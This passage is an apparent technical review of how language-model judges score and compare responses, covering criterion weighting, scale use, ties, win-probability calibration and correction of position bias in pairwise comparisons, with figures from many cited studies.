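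De Rooij and colleagues compromise between the two by writing each weight as the average weight plus a deviation and penalising large deviations, so that the weights stay close to equal unless the data strongly favour a difference. This reduced prediction error in their test on questionnaire data. Economists face the same choice when they combine forecasts, where a simple average often beats estimated weights. Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts* that estimation error can explain this only if the best possible weights would have improved little on the simple average.

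Many rubrics for language models have criteria written for a single prompt, so there are no earlier cases from which to fit weights. Equal weights can then produce badly wrong scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but scores lower than a wrong answer that gains points for a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times.

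Their remedy is to show a language model two criteria at a time and ask which matters more for the prompt. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. Each preference implies that the preferred criterion should have a fixed multiple of the other's weight. An eigenvector calculation then combines these ratios into one set of weights, even if some contradict each other.

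With the judge's verdicts held fixed, these weights improved agreement with the benchmark preferences on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. When the model assigned all the weights directly, agreement changed by only −0.9 to +0.8 points. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed multiple separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look better than it is. However, its average advantage over the best rival held for every value they tried that was at least 2.

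Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found much smaller gains. They also held the verdicts fixed, and changing how the verdicts were combined moved accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 points. But their baseline already weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5, so they compared different weightings with one another rather than with equal weights. That explains only part of the disagreement, because direct weights of this kind gained little in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

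### Hidden weights from the use of the scale

A judge who stretches the scale on one attribute in effect gives it more weight, as the earlier example of halved differences showed. To see how much more, suppose the judge's rating is S(A,k) = a(k) + c(k)t(A,k), where a(k) is an offset and c(k) is the stretch, the number of rating points the judge gives for each point of true quality. Subtraction leaves

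d(k) = c(k)[t(A,k) − t(B,k)].

The stretch c(k) remains, so the attribute's effective weight is w(k)c(k). An attribute the judge rates over the full range therefore outweighs one rated within a single point.

In an extreme example from Dawes, one graduate applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers puts the first applicant ahead by 69.6, and the grades have almost no effect. Serious applicants have test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. Dividing each difference by the range for that measure gives 0.23 − 0.40 = −0.17, so the second applicant comes out ahead.

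The same thing can happen when every attribute has a five-point scale. Suppose a judge gives nearly every response a 3 or a 4 for correctness but uses the whole scale for clarity. Across many pairs, the rating differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 for correctness and 2 for clarity. In one pair, response A scores one point higher than response B for correctness and two points lower for clarity.

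| Attribute | d(k) | Standard deviation of d(k) | d(k) divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1 | 0.5 | +2 |
| Clarity | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | −1, B wins | | +1, A wins |

Although both attributes have a weight of 1, clarity accounts for 94% of the variance in D if the two differences are uncorrelated. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes the same problem in composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score. People choose weights to reflect how important each measure is, but a measure's influence on the score also depends on its variance. In most of the cases the paper analysed, no set of weights would have given the measures their intended importance.

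The usual fix, shown in the last column of the table, is to standardise each attribute by dividing its differences by their standard deviation. This removes the judge's stretch, but also real differences in how much the attributes vary. Suppose almost all responses are safe, and the safety ratings differ by one point in only 2% of pairs. The standard deviation is then 0.14, so after standardising, a one-point difference counts as about 7. That may be right if the difference marks a dangerous answer, but it's a serious mistake if the difference is only noise. The standard deviation alone can't show whether the judge is squeezing the scale or the responses are truly similar, so a developer needs responses of known quality to find out.

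Standardising also makes each label depend on the other pairs in the dataset. In a dataset where clarity differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the same ratings from the example would give a standardised sum of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and B would win again.

It is also a mistake to subtract the mean of the differences, as ordinary standardisation does. If A always comes from the new system, that mean is the system's average lead, so subtracting it would erase the result the developer wanted to measure. Subtracting the same mean from both responses' ratings is harmless because it cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other.

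Even when attributes are standardised, equal weights don't give them equal influence on the total. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) explains that an attribute that correlates more with the others contributes more to the total's variance. If two of three standardised attributes correlate at .8 and the third is unrelated to either, the first two each contribute 39% of the variance and the third contributes 22%. Halo raises correlations, so it can give extra influence to the attributes it affects most.

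Other schemes base the weights on how informative each attribute is. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) gives more weight to criteria whose scores better separate groups that differ on an external indicator of quality. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) argues against equal weights because they count an uncertain verdict as much as a confident one. It also notes that format and length are easier to judge reliably than tone or helpfulness. Weighting by confidence alone could therefore shift D towards attributes that are easy to check.

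A developer with enough trusted scores can estimate the stretch and the weights together. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ratings from ten judges, each rating one quality, to predict scores from a language model playing 14 kinds of people. A plain average of the ratings explained 49.8% of the variance in those scores, and a small neural network explained 57.8%.

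When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales without changing the order of their ratings, the plain average explained up to 40% less of the variance, while the performance of the learned combinations declined less. Some of these distortions were constant shifts, which subtraction would have removed, so the result overstates how much the distortions would affect preference labels.

### Ties and coarse scales

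Whole-number ratings often make D exactly zero. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how often three language-model judges produce ties. Each judge scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The judges gave each response a separate overall rating in three formats and compared responses in the other two, where slot bias affected the comparisons.

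One measure of how finely a judge distinguishes responses is the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. A probability of one in ten is equivalent to using ten score levels equally often. The table includes this measure and a related one based on entropy, and its last column shows how often the judge and GPT-4 gave the same response the top score.

| Format | Equally used levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
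|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 2 | 77–78% | 48.1–50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.4 | 60–66% | 48.3–58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 7–12 | 40–47% | 53.7–61.6% |

Picking at random would match GPT-4 35.7% of the time. The 0-to-100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the five-point scale but effectively provided only two to three times as many. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75% to 99.6% of their ratings were multiples of five.

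Kendall's τ-b, a common measure of rank agreement, makes coarse scales look better than they are. Suppose the correct order, from best to worst, is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. τ-b is about .82, but a system that selects the highest-rated response has to break the tie at random, so it picks a only half the time. By τ-b, the yes-or-no format was the best of the five for two judges and second best for the third. Gondara and colleagues recommend τ-a, which gives no credit for ties and is .67 in the example.

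They then tested whether the format affects training. They used one judge's scores to select training data, fine-tuned 66 models, and had four other judges evaluate the results. Models trained on the selected data often beat models trained on random data, but they could not detect a ranking among the formats. The yes-or-no format did worse than the 1-to-5 format in all 12 comparisons, but the gaps were small.

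With 300 test prompts, the study could reliably detect only win-rate differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more, so the format may still have smaller effects. The responses selected under different formats overlapped by only 2% to 15% on average, so many different selections may be good enough to beat random data.

A finer scale breaks ties, but not always correctly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked twelve judges to rate each response in a pair separately, then compared the results with GPT-4's preferences. We can use their figures to see what happened to ties when the scale changed from 1–5 to 1–10.

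| Judge | Ties, 1–5 → 1–10 | Right winner | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% → 27.1% | 50.1% → 61.2% | 7.4% → 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% → 33.8% | 16.9% → 34.3% | 14.1% → 31.9% |

About 72% of the net reduction in ties became correct labels for Llama, compared with 49% for InternLM, which is no better than chance.

Weighting each possible rating by the probability the judge gives it also produces finer scores. If a judge gives a 4 a probability of .6 and a 5 a probability of .4, the response scores 4.4. Such scores matched or beat ordinary 1-to-10 ratings for most of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, by up to 5 percentage points on average. Averaging repeated ratings can also help, but only if the runs differ, because, as *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* points out, averaging can't recover variation that the scores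 never contained.

### When more attributes break ties

Combining several attributes can still leave many ties, because leads on different attributes can cancel. Suppose a judge answers yes half the time on each criterion, independently for each response. One criterion produces a tie in 50% of pairs. With four independent criteria and equal weights, D is still zero in 27% of pairs, and with ten, in 18%. If the judge answers every criterion from one overall impression, the tie rate stays at 50% for any number of criteria.

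Unequal weights break more of these ties. With four criteria, all four differences are zero in only 6% of pairs, and suitable weights would break every other tie. But when two leads cancel under equal weights, the winner under unequal weights depends entirely on how the developer ranks the attributes, so unequal weights make sense only if the developer has a reason for that ranking.

An extra attribute can also make other labels worse. In the earlier example with noisy ratings, A's true lead is one point but B wins 24% of the time. Suppose we add a fifth attribute with the same weight and as much noise as each of the other four. B then wins 26% of the time if the responses are truly equal on the new attribute, and 17% if A is truly half a point better on it. The new attribute makes the wrong label less likely only if A's true lead on it is more than about 0.12 points.

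It is safer to use the extra attribute only when D is zero, because then it can't change any other label. It helps if it picks the right response in more than half of the tied pairs. If the responses are equally good, there is no correct winner, and it's better to keep the tie or drop the pair, as Wang and colleagues did.

### From a signed difference to a win probability

A label doesn't show how likely it is to be right. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes estimating this from a small set of pairs with trusted labels. The developer fits a curve that converts D into the probability that A is truly better, then applies it to the unlabelled pairs. One choice is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, with D multiplied by a number β:

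P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)).

β sets how strongly each point of D affects the probability, and the developer estimates it from the trusted labels. Swapping A and B changes the sign of D, and because the curve is symmetric, a probability of 70% becomes 30%.

We assumed a β of 1 when we converted the example's D of +1 into a probability of 73%. If the trusted labels gave a β of 0.5 instead, a D of +1 would mean 62% and +3 would mean 82%. The labels would stay the same, because any positive β gives the response with the higher total a probability above 50%. Averaging the probabilities over many prompts gives an estimate of how often one system beats another. The trusted pairs should be separate from the pairs the developer evaluates, and the margin of error should include the uncertainty in β.

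The symmetric curve can't correct a bias towards one system. Suppose A's responses are always longer and the judge adds one point to A's total for length. Pairs with a D of +1 are then evenly matched, but the curve still gives A more than a 50% chance of being preferred. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on features such as length, and the trusted labels make this possible.

Sood tested the idea on public data with 480 responses that both GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 had scored, treating GPT-5's scores as the reference. The two sets of scores correlated at .390, and 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85. When GPT-4.1-nano scored two responses differently, the sign of the difference matched GPT-5's in 73.6% of pairs. When it scored them the same, GPT-5 preferred either one about equally often. With each tie counted as half right, agreement was 64.1%, which implies that GPT-4.1-nano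 tied about 40% of the pairs.

These figures come from 111,400 pairs built from 480 responses. Each response appears in hundreds of pairs, so the figures describe this sample, and a margin of error that treats the pairs as independent would be far too small. The pairs also generally compare answers to different prompts, so a judge's offset for a particular prompt doesn't cancel.

Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge tied 23 of them and got 22 of the other 26 right, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 22 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system, and the judge was right on only four of the remaining eight untied pairs. The 84.6% therefore mostly shows that the judge can recognise a very bad answer, and eight pairs are too few to estimate its accuracy on close ones.

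### What the sign discards

Taking the sign of D discards the size of the lead and which attributes produced it. Suppose A leads by half a point on two prompts and trails by three points on another. A wins two of the three labels, but B's mean rating is 0.67 points higher. A developer who wants to avoid rare but serious failures needs to know the size of each lead.

Keeping only the sign of D helps when the judge's scale is unreliable, because squeezing every attribute equally doesn't change the label. As Sood argues, the information lost may have been false precision. Stretching some attributes more than others can still change the label, because it affects D itself.

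If the sizes of the D values are meaningful, using only their signs wastes data. For two closely matched systems whose D values are normally distributed, comparing them by labels takes about 57% more prompts than comparing them by average D. Training a reward model only on labels also gives a lead of 0.1 the same weight as a lead of 3. Training it on the calibrated probabilities would keep some of that difference, since a narrow lead would count as only slightly better than a tie.

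## Subtracting separate ratings compared with asking which response is better

A developer can have the judge rate two responses separately and subtract the ratings, or show it both responses and ask which is better. Both methods produce a signed preference, and both can carry a response-linked bias. An offset distorts neither result, because subtraction removes it and a direct comparison has no ratings for it to shift. The main differences are that separate ratings lose small differences to rounding, while direct comparisons are susceptible to slot bias.

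Rounding hides small biases as well as small differences in quality. In the earlier example, A and B both got a 3 although their true qualities were 3.4 and 2.6. A judge who saw both responses might correctly choose A. Now suppose both have a true quality of 3, but the judge favors B by 0.3 points for its confident tone. The separate ratings are again 3 and 3, which is now correct, while a judge comparing the responses directly may wrongly choose B. We should therefore expect direct comparison to do better when the small differences between responses are mostly differences in quality, and worse when they are mostly superficial.

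### Real differences that separate ratings miss

Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The ratings, from 0 to 100, correlated .47 with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation fell to .27 when Landesberg measured each response against the average for its own prompt. Only these differences within a prompt remain when we subtract the rating of one response from that of another to the same prompt.

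Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. We can calculate from these shares that about .41 of the .47 correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses overall, and only about .06 from agreement about which response to a prompt was better. Subtracting two ratings for the same prompt cancels the larger part, so a decent overall correlation is weak evidence that the signed differences are right.

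GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. To measure the effect on selection, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random selection that the judge achieves. Choosing the top-rated of the four responses, with ties broken at random, gave a recovery of 21.0%.

Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie allowed, and set the results beside those from the separate ratings.

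| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from 3,662 pairs whose separate ratings were equal but whose reference scores differed. When comparing the responses directly, the judge chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Breaking the ties at random would be right half the time, so these pairs account for about three-quarters of the rise from 60.5% to 80.6%. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, as expected if the judge was responding to quality. The recovery figures for both methods are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response,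 which the judge almost always rejected.

Human raters also see differences that their own ratings don't record. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the direct preferences that annotators gave alongside their *HelpSteer2* ratings. Each annotator rated both responses on the five attributes, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could reject both as invalid but couldn't call them equal.

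The averaged preferences had a correlation of .90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. A high correlation is unsurprising because the annotators had just given those ratings. But they still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Some of these preferences may reflect correctness or another attribute, in which case a weighted sum of all five attributes could have recovered them. The rest reflect differences too small for a five-level scale to capture.

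These lost distinctions may matter in training. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models were weaker when trained on preference labels derived from rating differences. They suggest that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who rank them, so ratings can't fully replace a comparison.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same work

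The largest gap between the two methods comes from legal work. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision and completeness. This let the researchers check each method against the quality they had asked for.

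The lawyers compared the three answers in pairs on half of the tasks they completed. On the other half, they scored each answer against an expert-written rubric that awarded points for required content and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. Subtracting one answer's rubric total from another's gives a signed difference like D.

The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of direct comparisons. That answer received the higher rubric total 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was .908 for comparisons and .150 for rubrics.

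The second gap looks larger because pooling magnifies a small advantage. There were about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels on a task. If each judgment were independent and right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. If each were right 54.2% of the time, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. The pooled figures therefore show how accurate a large group of lawyers can be. For a single judgment, the difference is about 13 percentage points.

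Ties again explain part of the rubrics' weakness. When the researchers compared the points that different quality levels received on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics may also have covered different things from the six dimensions on which the answers differed, so a better-matched rubric might have done better.

Length also complicates the result. Answers with higher intended quality were nearly always longer, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated lower-quality answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and lawyers from the original study judged 300 such pairs. Under a model that assumes being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length.

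If that share applied to all the comparisons, the part unrelated to length would be about 6 percentage points above chance, close to the 4 points for the rubrics. Length may have affected the rubric scores too. But longer legal answers may cover more exceptions and competing readings, so we can't treat the whole association with length as bias. The study shows that comparisons recover the intended order better, but not how much of that improvement comes from better judgment of quality.

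All eight language models tested also chose the answer with the higher intended quality more often in direct comparisons than with rubric scores. One of them, GPT-5.4, gave better answers more positive points but also deducted more from them, so the extra points and extra deductions largely offset each other. Removing the deductions greatly improved how well its rubric scores ranked the answers, but made little difference for the lawyers.

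### Superficial differences that direct comparison exaggerates

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested what happens when the small difference between two responses is irrelevant. They took pairs from MT-Bench and recorded which response each judge preferred. Then they had a language model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked each judge again. They counted a flip if the rewritten response now won.

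Averaged over four open-weight judges, about 35% of direct comparisons flipped after a response was rewritten, compared with 9% of preferences derived from separate scores on a seven-point scale. The size of the judge made little difference. In direct comparisons, the smallest and largest models flipped 32% to 38% of the time. These flips may not all be errors, because no one independently checked that each rewrite left the quality of the response unchanged.

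In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each and used software to confirm that the responses followed them. They told the judges to consider only these instructions, so a plain response and an assertive one that both complied should have tied. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

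High tie rates are correct here because the researchers made the responses equal. In Landesberg's data, where the responses usually differed, a tie rate of 60% was the main problem. Therefore, neither a low flip rate nor a low tie rate is enough to recommend a method.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 misleading pairs from LLMBar, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. In one example, the prompt asks for a witty headline about spinach and intelligence, and the judge prefers the livelier pun to the headline that people chose. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

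| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate | Misleading pairs, direct | Ordinary pairs, separate | Ordinary pairs, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

All four judges did better with separate ratings on the misleading pairs and with direct comparison on the ordinary ones. But the loss from comparing misleading pairs directly shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points, or about six pairs, for GPT-4o. All four models are old, and the trend suggests that a strong current judge might lose little by comparing directly. The flips that Tripathi and colleagues found in models with 70 billion parameters or more are a reason for caution, although those models are no longer current either.

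Jeong and colleagues also used different kinds of rating in the two halves of the table. On the ordinary pairs, they used the judge's rating as it stood, so equal ratings became ties, which count as errors when people chose a winner. This probably explains some of the advantage of direct comparison on those pairs. On the misleading pairs, they weighted each possible rating by its probability, which leaves few ties, so rounding can't explain why separate ratings did better there. Seeing the two responses together seems to have made the judge give more weight to superficial qualities.

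When the judges chose the wrong response, they had often identified its faults. Jeong and colleagues asked them to explain their direct comparisons and read 100 explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied pairs of responses that LLM judges rated almost equally. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the two responses to each of 29 tasks 50 times and compared them directly 50 times. Their average scores for the two responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the judges usually picked a winner in the direct comparisons.

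On average, 13.6% of the repeated verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. On the typical task, however, only 4% to 6% did, so a near-zero difference in scores often went with a very consistent preference. The judge could have been responding to something trivial, or to a real difference that the scores had no room to show, since both responses averaged more than 9 out of 10. Yagubyan had no human labels for these pairs, so we can't tell which from the data.

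### Separating slot bias from preference

Running every direct comparison in both orders makes it possible to measure slot bias as well as remove it.

Let v be the judge's verdict as a margin in favour of whichever response is in the first slot. Write q for the judge's preference for response A over response B, and b for its preference for the first slot. When A comes first, both push in the same direction. When B comes first, the preference for A counts against the first slot, but the slot bias doesn't change:

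v(A first) = q + b

v(B first) = −q + b.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes q:

q = [v(A first) − v(B first)] / 2

b = [v(A first) + v(B first)] / 2.

Suppose a judge gives verdicts from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favor the response in the first slot. With A first, it gives +2, meaning that A is much better. With B first, it gives +1, meaning that B is slightly better. The verdicts contradict each other, but together they show a slight preference for A, q = (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5, and a strong preference for the first slot, b = (2 + 1)/2 = +1.5. If the judge had only named a winner each time, we would have one win for each response and no sign of the preference for A.

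The method assumes that the slot bias is the same in both orders, which can fail at the ends of the scale. If the true values were q = +1 and b = +1.5, the first verdict should be +2.5, but the judge can't go above +2, so the estimates would be q = +0.75 and b = +1.25.

Gondara and colleagues used this method on three judges, with 500 responses per judge. Each judge compared every response with a fixed anchor, another response to the same prompt, in both orders. Each judge also compared each of 4,000 anchors with itself, where any verdict other than a tie must come from position bias or noise.

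| Judge | Slot bias b, −2 to +2 | Ties when a response faced itself | Correlation of q with the gap in GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.33 | 95.8% | .44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.33 | 99.6% | .37 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +0.89 | 42.3% | .10 |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second slot, and Nemotron leaned much more strongly towards the first. A correction that assumed every judge favoured the first response would therefore have made DeepSeek's and Qwen's bias worse. The self-comparisons also show that swapping the order is necessary, because DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always rated identical responses as a tie and showed their slot bias only when the responses differed.

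Removing b doesn't guarantee that what remains is useful. Nemotron's q was almost unrelated to the difference in GPT-4's scores for the two responses.

Slot bias can also decide the winner of a tournament in which a judge compares every pair of responses once. Gondara and colleagues ran one with four responses, where the first-listed response always took the first slot and the last-listed response always took the second. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so each position should have won about 25% of the time. But Nemotron chose the first-listed response on 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one on 44.6%.

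People may be less affected by response order. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. When they rated helpfulness separately, the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so asking directly which was better added no visible position bias. The second responses may have done better because stronger models wrote more of them, or because being read last helped them in both the ratings and the direct comparison. Separate ratings are free of order effects only if the judge hasn't just read the other response.

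### Agreement between judges, and the cost of a fixed order

The ceiling on what a single judge can achieve was much higher when Anand switched to direct comparison. Four judges compared responses from 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts, judging each pair twice in each order. With the two orders averaged, the ceiling was .986 (bootstrap interval .934 to 1.000). The judges had almost no individual biases towards particular systems, so one judge was enough for a reliability of .80.

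The estimate uses only 11 systems, because one had incomplete data. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and systems that differ widely are easier to tell apart, which raises the ceiling. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was .954 with the system first and .974 with the baseline first, and the interval for one of these estimates went down to .824.

Anand points out that even .824 is higher than the ceilings for separate ratings, which range from .600 to .798. But that range excludes the results for six current judges on the other sets of prompts, where the ceilings for separate ratings reached .929. Direct comparison probably makes judges agree more about systems, but how much more is uncertain. As with separate ratings, a bias that all the judges share would raise the ceiling.

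In the same experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. If this advantage were the same for every system, a developer could show every system's response first and still compare the systems fairly, because the extra wins would cancel when one win rate was subtracted from another, just as an offset does.

The advantage varied across systems, however, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one system. If the average of both orders is taken as the fair result, using only one order shifts each system's win rate by half its advantage. For two systems chosen at random, the resulting error in the difference between their win rates would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of that spread is sampling noise, because only about 20 prompts per system remained in the analysis.

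An error of that size matters because the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected was 7.0 points. Balancing the order removes the slot bias but leaves the noise. When one judge saw both orders, the smallest reliably detectable difference was still 10.1 points with 500 prompts and 9.8 points with 805.

### What remains after averaging both orders

Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the direction of a slot bias, but it also makes the judge look less responsive to quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work this out for a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge has its own sensitivity c, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to a difference in quality. With κ as the slot bias in log-odds, the model is

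log-odds(A preferred) = c[θ(A) − θ(B)] + κ when A comes first

log-odds(A preferred) = c[θ(A) − θ(B)] − κ when B comes first.

Averaging these two log-odds would remove κ exactly. But developers usually average the verdicts or the probabilities, and the relation between probability and log-odds is curved. Let F be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. When the responses are close in quality, the log-odds of the averaged probability are approximately

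c(1 − F²)[θ(A) − θ(B)].

A judge who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has F = .9 − .1 = .8, so the factor is 1 − .64 = .36. If c = 1 and A leads by one unit, the judge would prefer A about 73% of the time without slot bias. With this slot bias, it prefers A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% when A comes second. The average is 60%, which has log-odds of 0.39 instead of 1.

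The preference still favours A, and averaging the two orders still gives 50% when the responses are equal. For a single judge, the distortion therefore changes how strong a preference appears but not its direction. For example, it would pull the calibrated probabilities used in reward-model training towards 50%, unless the developer fitted the calibration curve to the averaged verdicts.

The distortion matters more when a developer combines several judges and gives more weight to those with higher sensitivity, or drops those with low sensitivity. A judge with a strong slot bias then looks like one that can't recognise quality. Liu and colleagues found that averaging both orders gave Llama-4-Scout an estimated sensitivity only 54% as high as the estimate from a statistical model that included slot bias. For gemma-3n-E4B, the figure was 71%.

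They also tested the formula on new data. They estimated each judge's slot bias on 594 prompts, then estimated the judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without that bias in the model. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − F², with a correlation of .99 on a logarithmic scale. Across four datasets, including slot bias in the model helped it predict held-out verdicts, and on three of them it changed which judges had the three lowest sensitivities. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, in agreement with human votes.

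A low apparent sensitivity is only partly misleading, because slot bias does make a verdict less informative about which response is better when the two are nearly equal in quality. For this model, the reduction is again 1 − F². The judge in the example would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts as an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of comparisons that it saw in both orders. No correction can recover much information from such verdicts, and it would be better to have that judge rate each response separately.

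### Conditions that favour each method

Direct comparison is less likely to mislead when both responses are honest attempts of similar quality, the judge is strong and the developer runs the comparison in both orders. Separate ratings often tie in such cases, and the differences they miss are often real. Direct comparison is also a good choice when ratings crowd near the top of the scale, as they did in Yagubyan's tasks, because the judge can still pick the better of two responses that would get the same high rating.

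Separate ratings are safer when the responses may contain features that appeal to the judge without improving the answer. This can happen when a developer trains a model against the judge or enters the model in a public ranking, since both reward whatever wins comparisons. Separate ratings are also safer when the responses may be equally good, or when a swap test shows that the judge's slot bias is large compared with its preferences.

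An advantage on single pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice from a larger set. Landesberg also tested selection from four responses, with direct comparison covering all six pairs for each prompt, and separate ratings did better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate ratings recovered 26.2% of the possible gain on 100 prompts, compared with 12.3% for direct comparison. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. Forty prompts is a small sample, and GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with separate ratings in the main test, so the levels in the two tests aren't comparable.

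A developer who needs separate ratings can reduce ties by averaging several ratings of each response. On 500 prompts, averaging five ratings cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. But the share of prompts where the judge chose the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Jeong and colleagues combined the two methods in PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyzes each response without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and chooses a winner. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% with direct comparison to 78.1%, the same as with separate ratings. On the ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, still above the 61.7% for separate ratings. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on either set. The combination therefore helps most with a weaker judge. It requires an extra call for each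 response, although the developer can reuse an analysis when the same response appears in another pair.

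## What attribute-level results show that a single label hides

A developer who keeps only the preference label can't recover the attribute differences behind it, and keeping D isn't enough either. Suppose response A beats response B by one point in each of two pairs.

| Attribute | First pair, d(k) | Second pair, d(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | +3 |
| Completeness | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity | +1 | 0 |
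| Conciseness | 0 | −2 |
| D, equal weights | +1 | +1 |

In the first pair, A is slightly clearer. In the second, A is far more correct but wordier. This difference matters to anyone deciding what to fix next. With four attributes on a five-point scale, there are 6,561 possible sets of attribute differences. Under equal weights, 480 of them give a D of +1, and 3,036 give the label "A wins".

### Levels, thresholds and the cause of a decline

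Subtraction also discards the level of the ratings. In the original example, A's ratings total 15 and B's total 14. Totals of 5 and 4, at the bottom of the scale, would give the same D.

In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about German law, a language model scores each answer on ten dimensions for a total out of 100. An answer needs at least 50 points to pass, as in the German state examination. A single preference label would show that an answer with 45 points beats one with 30, but not that both fail.

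Preference data can hide such failures. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could declare both responses invalid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those verdicts, so no label in the training data marks a pair as two failures. Reward models trained on preferences also lack a fixed scale. The best one in that study gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench, while models trained on ratings usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore use a model trained on ratings to keep only responses above a set standard, but can use one trained on preferences only to pick the best response to each prompt.

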